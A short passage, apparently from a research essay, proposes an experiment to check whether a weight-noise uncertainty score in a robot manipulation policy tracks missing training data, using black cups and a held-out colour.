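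The next step in testing for ignorance would be to add demonstrations and see which scores fall. In the black-cup experiment, researchers could train the policy on some black cups, leave out another unfamiliar colour, and measure the scores for both colours again with the same σ. A score that tracks missing data should fall for the black cups and stay higher for the colour left out. Neither Lee and Har nor Römer and colleagues tried this with weight noise.
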